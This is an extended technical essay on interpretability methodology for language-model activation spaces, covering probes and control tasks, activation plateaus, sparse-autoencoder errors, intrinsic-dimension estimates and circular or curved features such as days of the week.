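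Showing fewer points at a time reduces clutter and the area the points need. However, the distances now depend on how GPT5-mini words its descriptions, and two features can have similar descriptions but very different directions. The prompt can also affect the map. It marked the activating token with double angle brackets, and some descriptions mention these brackets as if they were part of what the feature detects. One of the subgroups that Marcílio-Jr and Eler highlight includes "placeholder markers" made of the same brackets, so the subgroup may partly result from the prompt.

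Concept Explorer also treats points far from any dense group as candidates for rare features. But a point may be isolated because its description is unusual or because UMAP placed it away from the others. The share of tokens on which a latent fires would show directly whether it is rare.

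## Probing and pushing activations in a mostly empty space

Researchers study what a direction in activation space represents by reading it or pushing along it. To read a direction, they look at which inputs score high along it or test how well it predicts a label. To push, they move an activation along the direction and watch how the network's output changes. Readings come from sampled activations, which leave almost all of the space empty, and pushing often moves an activation into the empty part.

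BERT and GPT-2 small, two much-studied language models, both have d = 768. Cutting each axis in half gives 2^768 cells, or about 10^231. Olah's argument about exponential volume allows for data that vary in fewer dimensions, but this changes the conclusion only if they vary in very few. The table shows the share of cells that a billion activations would reach if each were equally likely to fall in any cell.

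| Dimensions in which the data vary | Cells | Share reached |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | practically all |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | about 60% |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | less than one in a million |
| 768 | about 10^231 | practically 0 |

The cells are also too coarse to count as neighbourhoods. Two Gaussian vectors whose 768 coordinates all agree in sign are still about 60% as far apart as two unrelated ones.

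A sample that covers little of the space is still enough to estimate averages. The mean of a million activations along a fixed direction is accurate to about a thousandth of a standard deviation, whatever the dimension d. Problems arise when a method chooses the direction after seeing the data, because an almost empty space leaves so many directions to choose from.

### Labels that a plane can always separate

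A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations. It takes the dot product of the activation with a learned vector and outputs yes if the result is positive. The boundary between yes and no is a flat (d − 1)-dimensional surface through the origin.

In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many of the 2^N possible yes/no labelings of N points such a plane can produce. He assumed the points are in general position, which here means that no d of them lie on a common plane through the origin. Let L(N, d) be this count.

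1. Take a labelling of N points that some plane produces, and add a new point. The plane has the new point on one side or the other, so the labelling extends to N + 1 points in at least one way.
2. It extends in both ways exactly when a plane with the same labelling can pass through the new point. Tilting that plane slightly puts the new point on either side without changing the other labels.
3. A plane through the origin and the new point contains the whole line between them. Flattening the space along this line leaves d − 1 dimensions, so there are L(N, d − 1) labellings that extend in both ways.
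4. Therefore L(N + 1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d − 1). A single point can have either label, and so L(1, d) = 2. In one dimension, the only border is the origin itself, and so L(N, 1) = 2. From these starting values, the rule gives

L(N, d) = 2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For d = 2, the count is 2N, which is 6 of the 8 labellings of three points and 8 of the 16 labellings of four.

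The fraction of labellings a plane can produce, L(N, d)/2^N, equals the chance that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d − 1 heads. This chance is 1 for N ≤ d, so a plane can produce every labelling of up to d points. It is exactly one half for N = 2d. In high dimensions, the fraction drops abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around N = 2d. By the normal approximation in the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a plane at d = 768 can produce 99.99% of the labellings of 1,400 points, half of those of 1,536 points and 0.003% of those of 1,700.

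Suppose a probe perfectly separates the BERT activations of 500 French texts from those of 500 English ones. This is no evidence that BERT represents the language, because a plane could almost certainly separate the same 1,000 texts if we labelled them by tossing a coin. Penalising large weights reduces the problem, since the probe then cannot rely on directions in which the data hardly vary. Testing the probe on new texts is better protection, because a probe trained on coin-toss labels would classify only about half of them correctly. But this test also fails if the new texts repeat something the probe could memorise.

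### Control tasks

Because words recur, a probe that predicts grammar could memorise a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success this could explain. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and storing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

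| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden neurons was marginally the best at the real task, but it learned the random tags almost as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden neurons to ten barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

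The control also changed how ELMo's layers compare. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, so probes there can rely on memorised tags. They also tried an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. A linear probe on it was much less selective than one on ELMo's second layer (20.6 against 31.4) but nearly as accurate (96.3% against 96.6%), so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

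Selectivity is the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and its accuracy on a control task, where each word is given a random tag. Low selectivity can mean that the probe memorises easily or that the layer identifies words clearly, because activations encode which word is present and the random tag follows from the word. The assumption behind control tasks, that random labels leave nothing in the activations for a probe to find, is therefore too strong. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its own probe scored 74.48% on such a task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite.

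*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still treats selectivity as a standard baseline. It describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, but omits that each label has to belong to something that recurs, such as a word. If every occurrence of a word had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new text, and subtracting the control accuracy would subtract only chance.

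In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers patch (copy) them into another run. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

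### One direction, several meanings

Without labels, researchers usually read the inputs that score highest along a direction and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this with a neuron in BERT's last layer. The top questions from Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels showed characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Any one of these lists would have suggested a clear but wrong meaning for the neuron.

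To see how common this was, they computed one activation vector for each of 624,712 sentences from four data sets. They then made sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the top-scoring sentences for one of 25 neurons, some held those for one of 33 random directions, and 29 held random sentences. Two annotators read each set, knowing which data set it came from but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. The patterns changed with the data, and a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four data sets.

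High dimension alone would not produce such patterns. Among 200,000 Gaussian vectors with d = 768, the top ten along a given direction score about four standard deviations above the mean. The expected cosine between two of them would be about 16/768, or 0.02, which is smaller than the typical cosine of 0.036 between two random vectors, so they would have nothing visible in common apart from their score.

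Sentences on similar subjects lie close together in BERT's activation space. The sentences that rank highest along a direction therefore tend to come from the few groups that reach farthest in that direction, and every direction has such groups. A different data set fills a different region, so other groups rank highest. Bolukbasi and colleagues confirmed that the data sets occupy different regions by training a linear classifier that could tell most of them from one another. The classifier could not have separated hundreds of thousands of sentences in 768 dimensions by luck, according to Cover's count.

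They also tested whether the patterns come from such local groups. For each top sentence, they compared its dot products with the other top sentences to its dot products with its nearest neighbours. The two distributions overlapped more for directions with a pattern (0.026) than for directions without one (0.010). They conclude that the patterns arise mainly from local groups. The difference is statistically clear, but both overlaps are close to zero out of a maximum of 1, so the test is better evidence that local groups contribute to the patterns than that they are the main source.

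Unusual sentences also fill many places on these lists. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. In nearest-neighbour searches, by contrast, points close to the mean become hubs. The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the farthest 1% or even 10%.

Some directions do seem to have a stable meaning. For each neuron, the sentences were sorted into five groups by the neuron's value, and each of 915 common tokens was checked for a steady rise or fall in frequency from group to group. By chance, 1.7% of the neuron-token pairs would show such a trend in any one data set. Between 23% and 30% did in each data set, and 1.9% did in all four, which would hardly ever happen by chance. The tokens that most often showed a trend in all four were quotation marks and common words such as "can" and "is".

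The study covers only one vector per sentence from one layer of one model. Its most general lesson is that a clear pattern among the top inputs does not make a direction special, since random directions show such patterns too. SAE latents are not random directions, but a description based on a latent's 16 strongest texts, as in Concept Explorer, could reflect the data set in the same way.

### What a random push hits

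Pushing an activation along a direction can show whether the network uses that direction. The usual comparison is a random push of the same length, but in high dimensions this favours almost any direction that comes from data.

Suppose activations vary only within an r-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional activation space. A random unit vector has an average squared component of 1/d along any axis, so its r squared components within the subspace add up to r/d on average. For r = 50 and d = 768, this is 6.5%. A random push of length 10 therefore moves the activation by about 2.6 within the subspace and 9.7 perpendicular to it.

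The difference between two real activations lies entirely within the subspace where the data vary. A push of length 10 along this difference moves the activation almost four times as far within that subspace as a random push of the same length. If later layers respond mainly to movement within the subspace, the push will change the output more than a random one, even if it doesn't correspond to a feature. A fairer control uses random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, so that they vary as much in each direction as the data do.

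The network's response to a push in the other 718 dimensions is hard to predict, because its activations never varied there during training. The push may have no effect, or it may cause a response that no real input could.

### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, pushed activations in GPT-2 small's residual stream by increasing amounts after the first layer. The residual stream is the activation vector to which each layer adds its output. They measured the effect on next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

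Rotating a real activation in a random direction, while keeping its length the same, barely changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees, after which the output changed quickly. The range of angles over which the output barely changes is called an activation plateau. This plateau is wide, since a 40-degree rotation moves a vector by 0.68 of its own length. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau. The r/d calculation cannot explain the difference, because both kinds of activation received the same pushes.

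Heimersheim and Mendel expected plateaus because of theories of superposition. On these theories, interference would build up from layer to layer unless the network suppressed small errors, and in a network that does so, small pushes should have little effect. The results fit this prediction, but they also fit other explanations. A commenter on the report pointed out that a model that works correctly and represents features as directions would give similar results without superposition. Heimersheim, who ran the experiments, concedes that the plateaus may only show that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

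A second finding has held up less well. Pushes towards another real activation seemed to change the output sooner than pushes towards artificial activations with the same mean and covariance. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. A push from x towards a target y goes in the direction y − x, so it partly subtracts the original activation, which has a large effect by itself. When they replaced y − x with the difference between two other activations, real and artificial pushes had almost the same effect. Heimersheim has since added a note to the first report saying that he is less confident in the result.

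In general, subtracting seems to affect the output more than adding. Lee and Heimersheim cite earlier work by Jack Lindsey, who found that setting an active SAE latent to zero changed the output much more than doubling it, even though both changes move the activation equally far along the same line.

### Plateaus in other models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found plateaus in larger models. They took two prompts, moved from one's activation to the other's in 50 small steps, and measured how far the last layer's activation had moved from its original value. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very". For pairs like this, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped somewhere in the middle, then stayed nearly constant again. For pairs with similar meanings,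 such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed steadily.

They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. Untrained models changed almost evenly, so the network's design alone does not produce plateaus. They report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma.

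Janiak and colleagues conclude that the activation space consists of stable regions that correspond to differences in meaning. The evidence for the jumps is good, but the evidence linking the regions to meaning is weaker. It comes mainly from three similar and three dissimilar pairs of prompts, though a larger analysis of prompt pairs supports it. The dissimilar prompts also lead to different next words, so the regions could correspond to predictions rather than meanings. In the larger Qwen2 models, the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller.

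*Activation plateaus*, a project from 2025, looked for the source of the effect in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter and the jumps sharper with each layer between the push and the measurement. Freezing the outputs of the attention layers at their average over all steps made little difference, but freezing the outputs of the neuron layers removed the plateaus completely. A version of the model without LayerNorm also had plateaus.

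A calculation shows how small effects in each layer could add up. Let t be the position between two activations, with 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and suppose each layer changes t to 3t² − 2t³. One layer changes t only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.22 or from 0.7 to 0.78. After four layers, 0.3 becomes 0.005 and 0.7 becomes 0.995, so the output changes only when t is near the middle.

### The errors of sparse autoencoders

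The choice of control also affects how we judge SAEs. An SAE never reproduces an activation exactly, so researchers replace the original x with the reconstruction and check how much the model's predictions change. In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared this with replacing x by a random point at the same distance from x. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by KL divergence. He called the errors pathological because they seemed to damage specifically the information that the model's predictions depend on.

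Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the result with about 2 million tokens, then replaced the random points with ones whose errors had the same covariance as real activations. The effect of these random errors was generally much closer to that of the SAE's errors. At layer 6, in the middle of the network, the two effects were nearly the same, though the match varied considerably between layers.

The r/d calculation makes this plausible. For small errors, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error. If the model responded equally to r of the 768 directions and the SAE's errors lay entirely within them, a random error of the same size would have r/768 of the effect. A ratio between 2.2 and 4.5 then requires only an r between about 170 and 350. Real models don't respond this uniformly, but the calculation shows that a gap of this size can occur even if the SAE doesn't selectively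 remove important information.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the SAE error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs also do poorly in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. Gurnee's finding therefore correctly suggested that SAE errors are systematic rather than random, even if they are less harmful than his comparison implied.

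Low reconstruction error can also hide damage to the model's behaviour. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an individual's research log, describes cases in which the share of variance explained stayed high or rose in larger models while the SAE preserved their predictions less well. It attributes this to the growing variance of activations. For example, if one of 4,096 coordinates had a standard deviation of 200 and the others had 1, an SAE that reproduced only that coordinate would explain 91% of the variance. If the coordinate acted mostly as a constant bias, the SAE would still lose nearly all the information about the text.

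### Leaving the natural distribution

Even moving partway from one real activation to another can end where no real activation lies. Gaussian vectors with d = 768 have an average length of 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The point halfway between two typical vectors has a length of about 19.6, more than 11 standard deviations below the average.

In high dimensions, independent directions are nearly perpendicular, which shortens the vector at the midpoint of such a path. For two vectors of equal length with cosine c, the midpoint has √((1 + c)/2) of that length, which is 71% for perpendicular vectors and 97% for a cosine of 0.9. Janiak and colleagues expect the activation's length to stay nearly constant along most such paths because of the high dimension, but this is correct only if activations share a large mean, as many do. Changes in length cannot fully explain plateaus, because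 Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus while keeping the length constant.

An activation built from SAE latents may not be natural either. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) replaced each active latent in a real activation's sparse code with another that fired about equally often, keeping the number of active latents and their strengths the same. They pushed real activations towards several kinds of target in steps of 0.5 and recorded when the output changed fastest.

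| Target of the push | Average step of the fastest change |
|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 |
| Latents matched by firing rate and by cosine with the strongest latent | 43.5 |
| Latents matched by firing rate only | 49.6 |
| Random point with the mean and covariance of real activations | 52.5 |

Matching the cosines between latents brought the synthetic activations much closer to real ones. The exact step numbers deserve little weight, though, because all these pushes partly subtract the original activation, the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim found. A separate test started from the synthetic activations and pushed them all in random directions. Their plateaus were less pronounced than those of real activations, even when the cosines matched.

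The space is mostly empty because text can produce only a tiny share of the possible combinations of latents. A researcher who switches on one more latent to see what it does may therefore create a combination that the network has never processed. If the output then changes strangely, the cause may be the combination rather than the latent.

*Activation plateaus* also raises the possibility that a sudden jump marks where the path leaves the region of natural activations, rather than a border between two meanings. Earlier research had found that networks are less sensitive near their training data than away from it. The project did not test this explanation, but one test would be to search for real inputs whose activations lie close to a jump.

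Patching in an activation from a real run, as in the 2026 study of step-by-step reasoning, avoids vectors that no input could produce. But the vector may not fit the text around it, which would make the combination unnatural. When researchers add a direction instead, they can at least measure how strong it gets on real inputs and stay within that range. A result that appears only at ten times the normal strength is weak evidence about what the direction does in ordinary use.

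### Structure that the network may not use

An activation is a function of the input, so it can retain patterns in the input whether or not later layers use them. Any method that uses only activations may therefore describe the data instead of the network's computation.

Suppose a network represents French, English, legal text and casual text with perpendicular unit vectors, and its later layers read language and style separately. A French contract then activates two features, each with strength 1. An SAE could learn one latent for each combination, such as "French legal text", instead of one for each feature. A single latent with strength 1.41 would then reproduce the activation exactly. This code has fewer active latents and a smaller total strength (1.41 instead of 2), so training favors it even though the network never uses the combination.

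The size of the SAE limits this effect. An SAE would need 200 latents to represent 100 languages and 100 styles separately, but 10,000 to represent every combination. A smaller SAE might therefore learn features closer to the network's own than a larger one would, but we can't tell from the activations which size is right.

Untrained networks provide direct evidence for the worry. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs for trained and random models had similar scores for reconstruction and for automatically generated explanations of their latents. The random models had learned nothing, so this interpretable structure must come from the text and the network's design. Good average scores are therefore weaker evidence that an SAE has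 found what a model learned. The two sets of latents may still differ, since a latent for a single token and a latent for an abstract idea could have equally accurate explanations.

If pushing along a latent changes the output, that is evidence that the latent's direction overlaps with something the network uses, but it cannot show that the network uses this exact direction. In the example, the combined latent's direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the French direction. Removing it from a casual French text would halve the strength of French and change the text's apparent language. The latent would then look like part of the network's computation, even though the effect comes from its overlap with the French direction.

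A more ambitious reply is to include the network's later computation when looking for features. End-to-end SAEs do this by learning to preserve the model's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim expected pushes along their features to have larger effects than pushes along those of ordinary SAEs, but found no such advantage. With about 30 active latents, pushes along the purely end-to-end SAE's features had the smallest effect of the three kinds of SAE they compared. They suspect that its feature directions are spread more evenly over the whole space. In that case, more of each push would be in directions along which the data hardly vary, and the test would be weak evidence about whether the features are the right ones.

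This problem matters less for flagging French legal texts than for changing how the network handles French. The combined latent is enough for flagging, provided that it also works on texts from other sources, but changing the network's behavior requires the direction that its later layers use.

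## Same-word clusters and curved features

When activations form tight groups or lie along a curve, close neighbours have something in common that people can name, even if the space is mostly empty. In language models, occurrences of the same word form tight groups, and some quantities, such as the day of the week or the number of characters in a line, form curves. Larger distances are much harder to interpret.

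### Neighbours that share a word

In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) studied how the choice of words in a data set affects its geometry. They took four-sentence passages from Wikipedia, cut each one off right after a noun in the fourth sentence, and recorded the model's activation at that noun in every layer. Each data set had N = 10,000 passages, but the number of distinct nouns varied in eleven steps from 1 to 10,000. With 25 nouns, each noun ended 400 passages, and with 5,000 nouns, each ended two.

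For each activation, they then measured what share of its q nearest neighbours belonged to the same noun, where q is the number of other occurrences of that noun. The share would be 100% if the clusters were perfectly separate and, for 5,000 nouns, about 0.02% if there were no clusters. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, a language model with d = 4,096, it was close to 100% for every data set. With 5,000 nouns, only one of the 9,999 other activations belongs to the same noun, and it was nearly always the nearest. In the last layers, the share fell to between 20% and 40% for the most diverse data sets.

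These clusters are a clear example of the exception to Beyer and colleagues' theorem. They are almost automatic in the first layers, because the model starts from the same embedding for every occurrence of a token and only then mixes in the context. Their survival into the middle layers is more surprising. They weaken in the last layers, for reasons that Osman and colleagues say are not fully understood. One plausible reason is that these layers prepare to predict the next token, which depends on the rest of the passage as well as on the noun.

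The nearest neighbours of a middle-layer activation will therefore mostly come from other occurrences of the same word, if the data contain enough of them. To learn what else the activation represents, a researcher has to exclude those neighbours or use data in which each word occurs only once.

### Estimating dimension from neighbour distances

The same clusters also affect estimates of intrinsic dimension, because the usual estimators use only distances to near neighbours. The simplest, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses each point's two nearest neighbours.

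1. Suppose the data around a point evenly fill δ dimensions. The number of points within distance t then grows as t^δ, just as volume does.
2. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbour. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within a fraction u of that radius is u^δ.
3. It follows that ln(r₂/r₁) has an average of 1/δ.
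4. Averaging over all N points and inverting gives the estimate

δ ≈ N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

An estimate of 2 means the second neighbour is typically 65% farther away than the first. For an estimate of 10 the difference is 11%, and for an estimate of 50 it is 2%. High estimates therefore depend on very small differences between distances.

These estimates also assume that the data fill the ball evenly, which is hard to satisfy in many dimensions. If 10,000 points evenly fill a disc, the nearest neighbour of the centre is at about 1% of the disc's radius. In a 50-dimensional ball, it is at about 83% of the radius. The "local" ball around a point then extends past the edge of the data in most directions, so the number of points inside it grows more slowly than t^δ and the estimate comes out too low. For 10,000 Gaussian vectors that vary in all 4,096 dimensions, the formula would give only about 400.

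Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, compared estimates with the true dimension of simulated data and found that the estimates fall much further below the true dimension as it rises. Researchers therefore often treat an estimate as a lower bound and rely only on comparisons between layers or data sets. These comparisons are safe only if the error is similar in each case.

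### How scale changes what the estimate measures

Osman and colleagues used the GRIDE estimator, which uses the neighbours at ranks q/2 and q instead of the first and second. In δ dimensions, doubling the number of points in a ball requires a radius 2^(1/δ) times as large, so the estimate of δ is roughly ln 2 divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the distances to the two neighbours. A larger q makes the estimate less sensitive to noise but also makes it describe a larger region.

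Once the region extends beyond a single word's cluster, the estimate no longer describes that cluster alone. If there are w distinct nouns, each with N/w occurrences, a noun can supply at most N/w − 1 neighbours for any of its own activations. The neighbour at rank q must then belong to another noun once w reaches N/q, which is about 156 for q = 64, and the neighbour at rank q/2 must do so once w reaches twice that number. The table shows three of the data sets at q = 64.

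| Distinct nouns | Occurrences of each | 32nd neighbour | 64th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | Can be the same noun | Can be the same noun |
| 250 | 40 | Can be the same noun | Must be another noun |
| 500 | 20 | Must be another noun | Must be another noun |

With 100 nouns, the estimate describes how one noun's activation varies with its context, while with 500 it is much higher and describes how different nouns lie relative to each other. The formula N/q has no adjustable constants and predicted where the change began at all six values of q, from 16 to 512. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against q divided by the number of occurrences per noun, the curves for all six values nearly coincided. The change also occurred at the predicted point in seven other models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Pythia families, with another estimator, and in data that mixed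 nouns with other kinds of words.

The estimate can be meaningless between the two conditions, when the 32nd neighbour lies inside the cluster and the 64th outside it. In the earlier example of tight Gaussian clusters, other members of a cluster were about 9 away and all other points about 91, so the ratio would be about 10 and the estimate 0.3 dimensions. Word clusters in a real model are less separate, but the effect is still visible. The data sets in transition had low estimates in the early layers, which rose to match the high estimates of other data sets in the last layers, where the clusters weaken. This produced a second, sharp peak late in the network, which Osman and colleagues identify as an artefact.

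Even when all neighbours share a noun, the estimate depends on how often that noun occurs. Data sets with fewer nouns had higher estimates, and Osman and colleagues conjecture that a larger cluster includes more of the ways context can change a word's activation. Sampling alone could also explain the higher estimates. With 100 occurrences, the 64th neighbour is farther away than most of the cluster, and at that distance the number of points grows slowly. With 10,000 occurrences, it is among the closest 1%. In a Gaussian cluster with thousands of dimensions, the second estimate would be more than three times the first, even though the distribution is the same.

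Ignoring same-word clusters can reverse a finding. Osman and colleagues compared nouns with prepositions at q = 128, using 10,000 samples of each, and nouns had higher estimates in nearly every layer. But the sample contained more than 2,600 distinct nouns, each occurring about four times on average, and only about 43 prepositions, each occurring about 230 times. The estimate therefore mostly described differences between words for nouns and variation within a word for prepositions. When both samples had 25 words with 400 occurrences each, prepositions had the higher estimates. The matched comparison suggests that context changes the activation of a preposition in more ways than that of a noun, but it doesn't measure the variety of nouns as a class.

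One way to match vocabulary is to compare the same tokens before and after training. *Less is More* (2025) does this for RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, by applying the two-neighbour formula within the 128 nearest neighbours of each token. After the researchers trained the model further on a set of dialogues, the estimates fell by 1.19 standard deviations on new dialogues from the same collection. On Wikipedia and Reddit texts, they changed by 0.1 standard deviations or less. The change is hard to attribute to vocabulary, since the words and their contexts were identical before and after training. The estimates varied widely from token to token, which a single figure for a whole layer does not show.

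### Can the dimension rise from layer to layer?

Estimates of intrinsic dimension tend to rise and then fall from the first layer to the last. According to Osman and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that the estimates in language models rise sharply in the middle layers and collapse towards the output. Cheng and colleagues took the peak as evidence that the models combine abstract linguistic information there before refining it. Osman and colleagues found the middle peak both within single nouns and between nouns, so the vocabulary does not seem to cause it.

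Schulte and Rügamer argue that such a rise cannot be a rise in dimension. They define a point as having dimension δ if the share of the data within distance t of it shrinks like t^δ as t approaches zero.

1. Most layers have a limit L on how much they can stretch distances: two outputs are never more than L times as far apart as the two inputs. Standard attention layers have such a limit if their inputs are bounded.
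2. All the data within distance t of an input therefore end up within distance L·t of its output. The ball around the output contains at least as large a share of the data as the ball around the input.
3. As t approaches zero, the constant factor L stops mattering, so the share around the output cannot shrink with a higher power of t than the share around the input. The dimension can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise.

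Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of many networks, even when researchers measure each class of images separately. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension and are not even a consistent lower bound on it.

The theorem holds as distances approach zero, but estimators use the distances between actual neighbours. Suppose 1,000 points lie on a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001. The points are about 0.001 apart along the strip, so the formula gives a dimension of about 1. If a layer stretches the width by a factor of 10,000, the strip becomes a square and the formula gives about 2. The strict dimension is 2 in both cases, but before the stretch, the variation across the width was too small to affect which points were neighbours.

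In language models, the theorem also does not rule out the new variation between occurrences of the same word, because that variation comes from earlier positions. Researchers usually measure the activation at the last token, which attention computes from the activations at all earlier positions as well. The theorem applies directly only when the estimate covers everything a layer passes on, as it can in an image network.

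Schulte and Rügamer also point out that language models have a finite vocabulary. Finite prompts can therefore produce only a countable set of activations, which has strict dimension zero in every layer. This is a good reason not to call the estimates the dimension of a smooth surface, but it also makes the strict dimension useless for comparing layers.

Their experiments are more informative about what the estimates measure. With 10,000 Wikipedia prompts, the distances to the first and second neighbours grew in the early layers of three language models by about as much as the distances to the 32nd and 64th. Adding the same amount to both distances in a pair raises the estimated dimension. For example, neighbours at distances of 10 and 10.5 give about 20 dimensions, while neighbours at 20 and 20.5 give about 40. The number of coordinates cannot explain the pattern, because it was 4,096 in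 every layer. The average cosine between activations also hardly changed.

The estimates did closely follow a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over perpendicular directions. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest treating the estimates as a sign of this spread and reporting the spread alongside them. Their evidence is that plots of the two measures look similar, but the measures can disagree. For example, points along a tightly wound curve vary in only one way, yet their variance can be spread over many directions.

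### Days and months on circles

In most examples so far, a feature had one direction, and only its strength varied. Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024). They count a two-dimensional feature as genuine if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude would fail this test if they varied independently, because they would then be two separate features.

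To find candidates, they grouped the latents of SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by the cosines between their decoder vectors. They then rebuilt activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for the months and for the years of the 20th century. Mistral had circles for days and months. The published version, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), describes the shape as closer to a cone, because the feature's strength also varies and changes the radius. The new title is more precise, since the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat subspace and add to the rest of the activation, but describing them takes more than one direction.

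On a circle of seven evenly spaced days, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, days two steps apart −0.22 and days three steps apart −0.90. Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is, which would be impossible if the days were evenly spaced on a line from Monday to Sunday.

A circle in the activations may not affect a model's output, so Engels and colleagues tested whether models use it. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly and Llama 29. On 144 equivalent questions about months, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama 143. The researchers then located the plane of the circle in the activation at the day's name, moved the activation to another day's position in that plane, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards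 the one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt containing that day.

Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, even for positions off the circle. This affects how we should interpret adding a vector to an activation. If we add the Wednesday vector to a Monday activation at equal strength, the sum points exactly in the Tuesday direction. A researcher who treated "Wednesday" as an independent feature would instead expect a mixture of Monday and Wednesday.

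Positions between the days also have meaning. When the prompt contained "very early on Monday", the activation in Mistral moved towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. The circle therefore seems to represent time rather than just the names of the seven days.

GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, about as many as it would by guessing, so having a circle does not mean that a model can calculate with it. Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they do not know whether such features are rare or their method missed some.

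### A curve that counts characters

In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, a language model has to predict where each line ends. Its input is tokens rather than characters, so it needs to track how many characters the line already contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose that the researchers wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

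When the researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the 150 averages lay on a twisting curve. Six directions captured 95% of their variance, and in the first three the curve looked like a helix. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because only the count varies along it, but it bends through six dimensions. A linear probe could still predict the count very well from the activations after the first layer, explaining 98.5% of the variance, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model represents the count along a single direction.

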